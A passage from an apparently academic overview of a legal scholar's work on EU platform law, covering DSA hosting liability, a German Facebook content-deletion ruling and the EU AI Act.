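A critic might say this because the Commission's draft kept the three categories from 2000: companies that merely transmit data, companies that store copies briefly to speed up transmission, and hosts. A firm that rents out server space and a social network that ranks posts for millions of readers are both hosts, though the network has far more influence on what people see. The Court of Justice had tried to distinguish between hosts by asking whether they play an active role. In June 2021 it held in *YouTube and Cyando* that a video platform does not lose its protection merely because it recommends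 videos automatically.

The legislature kept the three categories in the final DSA of October 2022 but responded to changes in the industry by adding duties that grow with a company's size and reach. Compared with the draft, it extended transparency about recommendation systems from the largest platforms to nearly all of them. It also banned deceptive interface design and created duties for very large search engines. Whether a search engine enjoys the liability exemption still depends on the individual case. This is a weakness even in how the law handles existing technology, since search engines were already widespread in 2000.

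In December 2025 the Court of Justice also narrowed the exemption, deciding in *Russmedia* that the operator of an online marketplace cannot rely on it to avoid data protection duties. An anonymous user had placed an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the operator must identify advertisements containing such sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person whose data they contain.

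### Deleting lawful posts

A platform may also delete too much. Janal addressed this problem in a chapter on a German judgment about Facebook, published in *Content Regulation in the European Union* (2023), the volume by von Ungern-Sternberg, Wendel and colleagues. The chapter concerns community standards that forbid harmful but lawful content. The editor, von Ungern-Sternberg, says the chapter compares the approach of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, with the law under the DSA.

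Facebook had removed posts about migrants as "hate speech" and temporarily blocked the users' accounts. In July 2021 the court held that a private network may in principle forbid more than the criminal law does. But Facebook's standards are terms of business, and German courts strike down terms that put the other party at an unreasonable disadvantage. To apply this test, the court weighed the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business.

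The court concluded that the network must commit in its terms to telling users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, and about a planned account block beforehand. It must also commit to giving reasons, letting users reply and then deciding again. Facebook's terms contained no such commitment, so the clause was void and Facebook had to restore the posts.

The DSA gives users much of this by statute. Hosts must give reasons for a deletion or a block. Platforms above a certain size must offer a free complaint procedure for at least six months and may not leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Users can also turn to a certified dispute settlement body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Platforms must take users' fundamental rights into account when they apply their terms.

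The DSA generally lets a platform block an account and explain the decision at the same time, while the German court required that the user be heard first. Someone who earns a living through an account can lose income if it is blocked for even a few days.

The other concerns the consequences of a breach. The German court could declare the clause void, which removed Facebook's right to delete. The DSA provides for fines and damages but does not specify whether a platform must restore a post because it gave poor reasons for deleting it. National contract law may have to settle that question.

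It is harder to say whether German courts may keep their stricter rule. The DSA is meant to harmonise the field fully, so member states should not add their own requirements on matters it covers, and a judge who demands a prior hearing appears to add one. On the other hand, the German rule comes from the general law on unfair terms, which applies to gyms and banks as well as to Facebook. Janal had encountered a similar conflict between European rules and national codes in her habilitation thesis.

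### The volume on the EU's AI regulation

VIAF also lists under her name *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a German book on legal questions and compliance under the EU's AI Act. Eric Hilgendorf and David Roth-Isigkeit edited it, so Janal is a contributor. The book covers the draft Act, although its title refers to the "new regulation". It appeared in 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

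The basic design has not changed since. The EU bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems in detail and mostly leaves the rest alone apart from transparency duties. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, but the final Act has a chapter on them, which has applied to new models since August 2025. The legislature also added bans, for example on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and gave people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

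In her work on liability, Janal uses the word *Betreiber* for the party with continuing control of a system. In the German text of the Act, a *Betreiber* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The term in the draft was *Nutzer* (user). A hospital that uses a diagnostic program is therefore a *Betreiber* under the Act, while in Janal's sense the *Betreiber* is more likely to be the software company. The private owner of a garden hub is not a *Betreiber* in either sense.

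The AI Act also doesn't give victims a separate claim for damages. Enforcing its duties is mainly up to the authorities, and people harmed by an AI system still have to rely on product liability or national tort law. Since the Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive, national courts have to decide how a breach of the Act affects such a claim.
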